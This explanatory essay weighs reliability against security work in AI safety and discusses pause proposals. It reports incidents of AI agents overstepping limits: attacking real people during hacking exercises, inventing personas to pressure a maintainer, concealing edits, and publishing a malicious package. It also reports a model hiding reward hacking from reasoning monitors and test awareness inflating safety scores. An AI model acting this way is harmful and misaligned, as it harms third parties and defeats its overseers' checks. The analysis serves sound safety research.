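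Requiring safeguards to be expensive to break can still work for harms that society can absorb, if testers keep measuring how much an attack costs and developers can withdraw a model when that cost falls too low. This works much less well for irreversible harms, because developers might learn that an attack has become affordable only when it happens. Safeguards that hold regardless of how much work an attacker does are more valuable against those harms. For example, a correct payment program with a $500 daily limit will enforce that limit however much someone tries to hack it.

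## Whether models' own failures look like accidents or like attacks

Models do harmful things even when nobody is attacking them. These failures are better evidence than jailbreaks about whether ordinary training produces adversaries, because in a jailbreak the adversary is a person. If the failures are random, developers can count them and reduce their rate, as airlines did with accidents. But if models behave harmfully because it earns a higher score or helps to finish a task, a low measured rate may not last as models get better at finding such behavior.

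Researchers can distinguish accident-like failures from attack-like ones, at least roughly, by changing the conditions. Shah and colleagues illustrate a mistake with an AI that overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Telling the AI about the maintenance should solve that problem. If an AI that has been told still overloads the line whenever that helps it meet a target, ignorance is not the cause.

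### Models that behave better but still slip

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, March 2026) is fairly hopeful, though its graphs sketch Barak's intuitions instead of plotting data. He thinks more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their specifications. He also sees little collusion between models and little scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. He calls this perhaps the best news in AI safety so far, because it lets developers use models to monitor other models when there is too much for people to check.

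Barak counts dishonesty, jailbreaks and *reward hacking* (exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task) among the unsolved problems. He says that alignment has improved more slowly than the stakes have risen. For example, if a new model fails half as often per task, but companies give it ten times as many tasks with twice as much at stake in each, the expected harm is ten times as great (0.5 × 10 × 2). He also denies that today's models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He expects that research to need many rounds of experiments, while companies use AI for increasingly important jobs.

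Some failures may be accidents, and repeating a test can help identify them. For example, if a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, testers can then ask each question five times and require a right answer every time.

If the model always fails on the same 3% of questions, asking again will make no difference and it will still score 97%. If it instead has a 3% chance of slipping on each try, independently, it will get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time:

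0.97^5 ≈ 0.86

A drop of that size would therefore suggest that many of the errors are intermittent. If the model also gains nothing from them, as when it misreads a picture, they are ordinary reliability problems, though they still compound over a long task.

### A penalty that selected for silence

A training accident at Google shows how selection can work without anyone intending it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In one small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking reached this reasoning by mistake. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the run. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, while solutions with the characteristics of reward hacking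 became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

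A developer who counted only the hacks that the model mentioned would have seen them fall by about 10%. But the total number of hacks rose by a quarter, and the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

This could happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Suppose that an honest solution scores 0.6 on average, a hack scores 1, and mentioning the hack lowers its score by 0.3. Training then favours the silent hack (1.0) over the open one (0.7), and both over honest work. Raising the penalty to 0.5 would put honest work ahead of open hacking, but silent hacking would still score highest. The optimisation is adverse even without a hostile mind, because the scoring favours failures that the developer's check misses. Shah had warned of this effect in his summary of Pace's post.

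One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model, but a comparable run gives some evidence about its cause. In that run the penalty could not reach the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate throughout. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, which supports Barak's view that scheming is rare. However, they report that it tried to game its grading in a few cases during training.

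### An attack on a real person

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

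In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise seem impossible to solve within its intended limits. That does not fully explain the behavior, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

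Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Those nine runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had created. Engineers who rely on many copies of a model to check each other need failures not to spread from one copy to another.

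The attack might still have resulted from a factual error. Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", so it may have mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by giving the model the missing facts.

A long-running agent cannot read its whole history at once, so the software periodically replaces that history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program generated realistic responses to its actions so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an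 attack would do harm.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. That instruction clearly had far more effect than the facts, which one would not expect if the model had attacked only because it misunderstood the situation.

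Six of the seven models the researchers compared in this way often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in three models, all from Anthropic. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

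### Errors that favour the task

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue instead of the one the evidence supports. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and often inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Evidence should change the odds according to

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if simulated) / P(evidence if real)

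Many human programmers use AI assistants and keep such a file, so the two probabilities are about equal and the odds should hardly change.

The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors should not all favour the same conclusion. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the maintainer really was a person. A model could use good arguments to reach that conclusion, but needed bad ones to argue that the maintainer was simulated.

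Anthropic made a better comparison with an incident from its own tests. In September Anthropic (2026) analysed cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

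Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the surrounding task. Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that the copies identified 79% of them as signs of a real system, while the model had interpreted only 1% that way during the incident. Some of this difference is reasonable, since the prompt had told the model, but not the copies, that it was in a simulation. However, when Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

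Another case looks much more like an accident. During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its systems could be reached from the exercise network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented many failures of this kind.

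These incidents also show how much a failure rate depends on which situations are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity across seven runs, which is one run in 69 million, or more than seven nines of reliability. But most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity for such an action. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its reliability over all the transcripts would have been a very poor guide to this behavior, and Anthropic's tests before release had never included a similar exercise. An attacker who knew about the weakness could create such a situation deliberately.

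### Selection during the task

Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of this tendency. It found some biased reasoning in training records, but this did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it. In Google's accident, by contrast, the selection clearly happened during training.

The search for a solution could supply some of the selection by itself. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for an agent to consider a great many approaches. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it considers 300 approaches outside the permitted limits and correctly rejects each one 99% of the time. The chance that it accepts at least one is

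1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

An error that is rare in a single decision becomes almost certain over a long task, because the agent keeps looking for approaches until one gets through. Better judgement would help, but a more persistent agent would consider more approaches and so have more chances to make the error. Rare errors cannot fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK tests, because it attacked in every sample with the 16 additions.

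These failures are closer to Soares's broom, which floods the workshop because it tries too hard to fill the cauldron. None of them looks like Yudkowsky's thief, who repays ten dollars while waiting for a chance to steal a billion. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had aims beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they were doing. The UK incident was worse on coordination and concealment, but the deception still served the exercise. The broom is an imperfect comparison, because an order not to attack stopped Mythos 5 most of the time and would not have stopped the broom.

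A model can defeat a safeguard without having hidden aims. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning after the event for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to judge that no real harm was occurring. The model did not need to plan this, since the bad arguments it used to justify the attack also misled the monitors. Anthropic's live monitors, by contrast, reliably caught this behaviour in tests, and the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three main incidents.

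Outside such exercises, agents have also targeted people. After a maintainer of the graphics library matplotlib rejected code from an agent running on the software OpenClaw, the agent published an article attacking him personally. Anthropic describes this as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind.

An agent under pressure to finish a task will look for a way around the restrictions that block its goal. Developers who want agents to respect restrictions therefore have to test those agents on tasks they cannot complete honestly, because an agent that can succeed within the rules has no reason to break them.

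### Whether good behaviour carries over

No set of tests can include every situation, so it matters whether a model trained to behave well in some situations also behaves well in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports encouraging evidence from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not the results of separate audits.

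Developers usually repair a failure by training on similar examples until it disappears. The last result shows that this may fix the model's behavior only on those examples. The other results suggest that training on reasons and principles can generalize further, which supports Pope's view that models tend to draw sensible general lessons from limited examples.

The UK experiments suggest that even this kind of training may have limits. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained to give good advice also behaved better. But Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the maintainer and then attacked him. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they could not check this without details of the training. If they are right, a model's answers to ethical questions are poor evidence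 of how it will act after failing at a task for twenty hours.

Newer models have done better. In Anthropic's simulation of the impossible exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in that training. In the UK experiments, the even newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. This is the steady improvement that Barak describes and that a reliability standard requires.

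The trouble is that newer models are also better at noticing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of Opus 5.5's improvement may come from recognising that somebody was testing its alignment, since models that noticed this generally did not attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments altogether because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much. Suppose that a model spots nine tests out of ten and never attacks in those, but attacks 30% of the time when it takes the situation for real work. Its measured rate would be

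0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30% = 3%

The tests would then make the model look ten times safer than it is. This can happen without the model hiding anything, but the effect on the measurement is the same as if it were. Researchers at OpenAI confirm that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and they worry that future models could use it to get around oversight. Barak similarly thinks developers must keep checking his good news on scheming, because models already know a good deal about their situation. If they did begin to scheme, it would be hard even to measure how well aligned they were.

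Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation only after stating, correctly, that it was a simulation. But Mythos 5 had mistakenly written that the real internet was a simulation too. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has recognised the simulation.

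## What to bet on when perfect security is unlikely

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose AI is safe, and the failure rates developers measure may not hold outside their tests. Companies are building more capable models anyway, so people who want to reduce the danger have to choose what to work on before they know whether safety requires security as strong as cryptography or only high reliability. A sensible choice depends on how much risk is tolerable and how much each kind of work would reduce it.

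### How much risk other fields accept

Older industries often decide in advance how much risk they will tolerate. A former ExxonMobil engineer used their limits to judge AI in an essay on reliability engineering, which MIRI published in December 2025 in a series that presents its authors' own views. Reliability engineers rate each hazard by how likely it is, usually over a year, and how bad the result would be. A well-run refinery's limit is about a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a death from any single hazard, which is roughly the average American's risk of dying in a car crash.

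NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission, and the engineer puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1%. Astronauts know the danger and volunteer for it, unlike people who live near a chemical plant, and companies demand much lower odds of an accident that could poison a city. The engineer says that companies in mature industries do not begin an operation if they cannot make it safe enough.

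For AI, the engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome. Experts in a 2023 survey gave it a median probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The nearest precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Arthur Compton, one of its leading physicists, reportedly would have stopped work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above 3 in a million.

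| Risk | Probability | Who could die |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery's limit for one hazard | 1 in 10,000 a year | One person |
| NASA's limit for crewed flight | 1 in 270 per mission | The crew |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million, once | Everyone |
| Extinction from AI, survey medians | 5% to 10% in total | Everyone |

A 5% risk is nearly 17,000 times as high as 3 in a million. The engineer warns against taking the comparison at face value, partly because the survey figure covers the whole field rather than one project for one year. Spread evenly over 30 years, a 5% risk comes to about 1 in 600 a year. That is still 17 times the refinery's limit, and it applies to everyone's life instead of one person's. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of safe AI and its effects on future generations. People accept dangerous surgery when the alternative is worse, so large enough benefits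 could justify a risk that would be unacceptable at a refinery.

Counting expected deaths would make the limit far stricter. A 1 in 10,000 chance of one death is 0.0001 expected deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the chance of extinction would have to be below 1 in 80 trillion to keep expected deaths below that. Hardly anybody outside cryptography works with odds that small.

These limits affect what evidence of safety would be good enough, but they don't determine how to make a system safe. To show by testing that a risk is below 3 in a million, developers would need about a million independent trials without a failure. They can run that many short conversations, but not that many trials of living alongside a superintelligence, so confidence there would have to come from understanding why a disaster will not happen.

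### Where the three-in-a-million figure comes from

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that its nitrogen nuclei fused. If the fusion heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton.

Compton's limit comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Buck wrote that Compton would not have proceeded if the chance had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage.

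Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in reply to a later article that repeated her figure. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The notes to Horgan's 1991 interview with Bethe, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, give Buck's figure as one in three million, a limit nine times as strict.

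The story is therefore poor evidence of what risk Compton would have accepted. The physicists' calculations are much better documented. The physicists found that hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, whatever the temperature, so the reaction would die out. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946, deliberately overestimating the danger wherever they were unsure of the physics. They still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

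AI developers have no comparable calculation for a superintelligence, and that matters more than Compton's exact limit. Even if he had accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000, a 5% risk would be fifty times too high.

### When a small improvement is worth having

Yudkowsky argues in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) that not every improvement in the odds is worth pursuing, even with so much at stake. The piece is a sequel to the dialogue between Coral, the security professional, and Amber, the philanthropist. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, does not plan to think about security until he has a working prototype. When Amber worries that people will trick the drones into handing over money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to do that.

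Amber asks Coral to give him a few tips, since raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would help a great many people. Coral replies that help of this kind does not add percentage points. It multiplies the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a project has a chance p of succeeding and somebody multiplies its odds by k, the new chance is

new p = kp / (1 − p + kp)

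She puts the odds against Mr Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1 and guesses that tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. The same fivefold improvement does much more for other projects:

| Chance of success before | Chance after a fivefold improvement in the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
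| 90% | 98% | 8 |

The chance of success follows an S-shaped *logistic curve* as effort increases, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A fivefold improvement in the odds adds the most to a project's chance of success when that chance starts at about 31% and rises to 69%.

The curve reasonably describes a project that needs many things to go right. If the project must clear six independent hurdles, with a 1 in 10 chance at each, its chance of success is one in a million. Removing one hurdle makes success ten times more likely, but the chance is still only 1 in 100,000.

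Coral would therefore leave Mr Topaz to fail and look instead for a project with a 15% chance of success. This is advice about where to spend effort, and tiny gains can still be valuable. If the goal were to prevent extinction, raising the chance of success from one in a million to five in a million would save 32,000 lives on average. That would easily justify an afternoon of advice, but not a career that could have raised another project's chance from 15% to 47%.

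One reader objected that Coral was far too confident, and asked whether she could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. The reader cited PayPal, which succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud, although its founders had not expected fraud to be a problem.

This objection greatly changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Coral has misjudged Mr Topaz and that his true chance is 15%. His overall chance is then about 0.15%, and her advice would raise it to about 0.47%. The gain is 800 times what she calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong. The same correction applies to MIRI's pessimism about AI. Even someone convinced by the arguments for near-certain disaster should allow for a mistake in them, and ordinary safety work might do a lot of good if there is one.

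Amber goes further and suggests assuming that Coral is wrong, because Amber cannot win otherwise. Coral warns that anyone who keeps making convenient assumptions ends up planning for an imaginary world. Five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, have only a 0.03% chance of all being true. It is better to consider both possibilities and weigh them by how likely they are.

### Reliability work or security work

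Imagine that the world is one of two kinds. In a forgiving world, ordinary training rarely produces an AI that works against its developers, as Shah and Pope expect. In an adversarial world, the AI or its search for solutions finds the weak points in whatever its developers build, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. A research group has enough money for either reliability work or security work. These numbers are invented:

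| | Chance of success in a forgiving world | Chance of success in an adversarial world |
|---|---|---|
| No extra work | 70% | 1% |
| Reliability work | 90% | 1% |
| Security work | 75% | 11% |

If f is the probability that the world is forgiving, the overall chances of success are

reliability work: 0.90f + 0.01(1 − f)

security work: 0.75f + 0.11(1 − f)

Reliability work and security work have the same chance of success, 36.6%, if the probability f of the forgiving world is 0.4. Reliability work is the better choice if f is higher. At f = 0.7, for example, it has a 63% chance of success, against 56% for security work. At f = 0.1, security work is better, with a 17% chance against 10%.

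People can therefore agree which world is more likely and still choose different work. With these numbers, someone who thinks there is a 55% chance that Yudkowsky is right should still prefer reliability work, because it helps more in the forgiving world than security work helps in the adversarial one.

These numbers favor security work because they assume it multiplies the odds by about 12 in the adversarial world, from 1% to 11%, while reliability work multiplies them by only about 4 in the forgiving world, from 70% to 90%. If security work also multiplied the odds by 4, it would raise the chance in the adversarial world from 1% to 3.9%. Reliability work would then be the better bet whenever the forgiving world was more than 16% likely.

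But if the adversarial world were less hopeless, with a 10% chance of success to begin with, a fourfold improvement in the odds would raise that chance to 31%. Reliability work would then be the better bet only if the forgiving world was more than 58% likely. The value of security work depends as much on how bad the adversarial world is as on how likely it is. So people who think that world is likely but nearly hopeless may have less reason to do security work than people who think it is less likely but survivable.

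Finding out which world is real is also useful. With the original numbers and f at 40%, a group that knew the answer in advance could always pick the right work, which would raise its chance of success from 36.6% to 42.6%. Experiments such as the British ones on why Mythos 5 attacked a real person are useful for this reason, even if they do not fix anything. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats the ability to track and forecast risk as a separate requirement from the ability to build AI safely, and adds the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

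### How delay, cost and rivals change the answer

Building a system securely usually takes longer. For a new kind of system, Coral's very optimistic minimum is two extra years or 50% more development time, whichever is shorter. The system will probably also do less. OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, has less than a tenth of the features of the more popular Ubuntu, because its developers can't examine that much code with the care they want.

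Good design can make strong security less burdensome. A reader pointed to Qubes, an operating system that keeps programs strictly apart, so engineers mainly have to trust the thin layer of software that separates the programs. Another reader replied that Qubes also supports Coral's case, because its designers put security first from the beginning and accepted slower graphics and a more restricted interface.

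Accepting weaker security is often sensible. A reader who had worked in fraud prevention said that banks spend much less on it than security experts recommend, because they can absorb the losses and reimburse their customers. Coral agrees that developers can fix bugs as they appear if the product cannot destroy anything important. Extra security is worth much more when nobody could compensate the victims.

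Delay can also cancel the benefit of security work. Suppose the work takes so long that a rival releases its own system first half the time, and in those cases the chance of success is what it would have been without the work. On average, security work then gives a 72.5% chance of success in the forgiving world and 6% in the adversarial one. Reliability work, if it causes no delay, is now the better bet whenever the forgiving world is more than 22% likely, instead of 40%. The result is the same if there is no rival but the group can do only half the security work and gets half the benefit. Half the work might give much less than half the benefit, though, since an attacker needs only one unsecured part.

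A developer cannot escape this problem by finding a faster way to work carefully. Coral points out that if everyone has the same tools, any method that speeds up careful work can speed up careless work even more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing agreement among American AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

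In a July 2026 statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet.

If everyone did slow down together, no careless rival would gain from it, but people would wait longer for the benefits. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He nevertheless argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

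A rough calculation shows why somebody could hold both views. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. That is a small part of a 5% risk, but the delay could achieve it only if people made progress on safety during that year.

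### Halting until the standard can be met

The engineer who wrote for MIRI thinks that a mature industry facing a risk this large would stop work immediately, and its most senior experts would study the problem until they agreed that the chance of catastrophe was far lower. The engineer recommends an international agreement not to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. This recommendation follows naturally from Yudkowsky's view that nobody will get a second try.

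Engineers call the danger that remains after all precautions the *residual risk*. The engineer very roughly expects a ban to reduce the risk of extinction by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research to reduce it by a further factor of 10. A 5% risk would then fall to between 0.005% and 0.05%, which is still about 17 to 170 times Compton's reported limit, and the engineer does not expect to reach that limit. So even the case for halting depends on making the risk much smaller, not on perfect security. The engineer also complains that no major AI company has published an estimate of the residual risk it is asking everyone else to accept.

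The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a similar plan with a fallback. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

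The main objection is that a halt would not happen or would not last. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their models, rather than being fixed as in a roll of the dice.

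He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Lifland welcomes the idea but estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would add a delay of two or three days. All these estimates are very uncertain. Two months is about a twelfth of the two extra years that Coral considers optimistic for a new kind of secure system.

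A halt can be worth attempting even if it is unlikely to last. Suppose a halt that lasted long enough for both kinds of safety work would raise the chance of success to 95% in the forgiving world and 50% in the adversarial one. If it collapsed, the chances would return to 70% and 1%. If there is a 40% chance that the world is forgiving, a lasting halt gives a 68% chance of success and a failed one about 29%. Reliability work and security work each give 36.6%, so attempting a halt is the best choice if it has more than about a 20% chance of lasting.

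That assumes a failed attempt does no harm. If only the careful companies stopped and a careless one took the lead, the chances might fall to 50% and 0%, and the halt would need about a 35% chance of lasting. A halt is therefore a better bet if it includes the careless companies from the start, or if the careful ones can restart quickly.

Others worry instead that a halt would last too long. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on heavy investment, which would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. wolajacy thinks a pause would probably turn into an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress, and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

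Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long halt is unlikely, because people will not forget about a technology that could benefit them so much. She compares worrying about one to refusing to let anyone put out the fire you are standing in, in case you can never get warm again. Her argument is persuasive about a permanent halt, but less so about a delay of several decades, because many people alive today would miss the benefits. Even if never building AI were as bad as extinction, a halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more percentage points than the chance that the halt would become permanent.

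### Improving the systems that exist

Barak agrees that governments and institutions are not ready for AI. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he calls this perhaps the best argument for a pause. But he doesn't think a pause is practical, and he is not confident that governments would use the time well. He would rather speed up progress on alignment by finding ways to use more computing power to make models more honest, more faithful to instructions and able to monitor large numbers of other AIs.

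Developers can start on this now without anyone else's agreement, and it also helps with misuse and everyday failures, whichever world turns out to be real. Barak wrote in early 2026, before 1,224 employees asked for the means to slow down and Amodei called for slower progress. An agreed slowdown looks less far-fetched now than it did then, although the employees said in their statement that the tools for one do not exist.

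The main objection to betting on better versions of existing methods is Barak's own point that alignment is not improving as fast as the stakes are rising. He adds that it is still far from the standards that high-stakes uses require. Unless that changes, this bet means accepting a risk that grows each year.

Repeated improvement also depends on seeing what went wrong. The engineer who wrote for MIRI distinguishes *evident failures*, which operators notice in ordinary use, from *hidden failures*, which they do not. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not notice a flat spare until they need it. A refinery can run for years with an emergency valve stuck open. Developers who train an AI until it passes their tests for deception may turn an evident failure into a hidden one, as in Google's accident with the penalty on written reasoning. Barak's approach works best if developers keep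 some tests they never train against.

In 2019 Shah gave a different reason for working with less than complete security: a stricter plan might take more time than people have. Even a much safer plan is no use if somebody else builds the AI before the plan is ready.

He also thought the evidence would affect how much time people got. If the whole world believed that building advanced AI would probably kill everyone, countries might agree not to build it. He thought agreement very unlikely if all the evidence suggested that an AI would work, and it was only possible that it would fail in some unexpected way. This is a serious difficulty for MIRI, since a system with hidden faults might look fine until the end. Incidents such as the attacks by Mythos 5 could therefore make a slowdown easier to negotiate.

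Shah left open how much time people would have, and his argument is weaker if they can get more. Lifland and Amodei disagree about much, but both want to slow development down. If they succeed, there might be time for some of the slower and stricter work. The strict plan would also have to be achievable in the time gained, and MIRI has not yet shown that it has such a plan.

### Planning for partial success

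Others expect that humanity will never meet a strict standard but may survive anyway. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2023 essay *Success without dignity* that fairly basic precautions and some luck might keep the first powerful AIs under control long enough to get useful help from them with safety research.

His title responds to a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky, who expected humanity to fail, proposed that people at least try to die with more dignity. Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, improving the odds from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against counts for as much as raising a 15% chance to 47%. This gives people a reason to keep working even when the gain in percentage points is close to zero. Karnofsky thinks the gain is often much larger, because he puts humanity's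 odds nearer to even, where the same relative improvement adds more percentage points.

If success depends partly on luck, it makes sense to prepare for different amounts of it. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out a series of plans that depend on how seriously people in power take the danger. Plan A assumes that governments are willing to work together to slow AI down. At the other end, Plan D is for a company whose leaders mostly ignore the danger, leaving a small group of worried employees to do what they can.

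In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) groups similar plans into two. He argues that people should work as hard as they can for a global pause that might last decades, and keep a backup ready in case that fails. In the backup, the leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest careless rival allows. They would spend that time on alignment research, using AIs close to superintelligence, and release their own superintelligence at the last possible moment.

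Alexander uses "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that careful companies should stop and careful employees should resign, whatever the rest of the industry does. He objects that this would give up the backup plan for little or no extra chance of a global pause.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander has attacked the weakest version of a pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which a company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment research and products, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. The company would lose some of its lead, but it would show that it was serious and could define the pause to suit its own teams. Irving also doubts that it would be easier to get a company to promise to pause under certain conditions than to get it to pause. To keep the promise,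 the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do.

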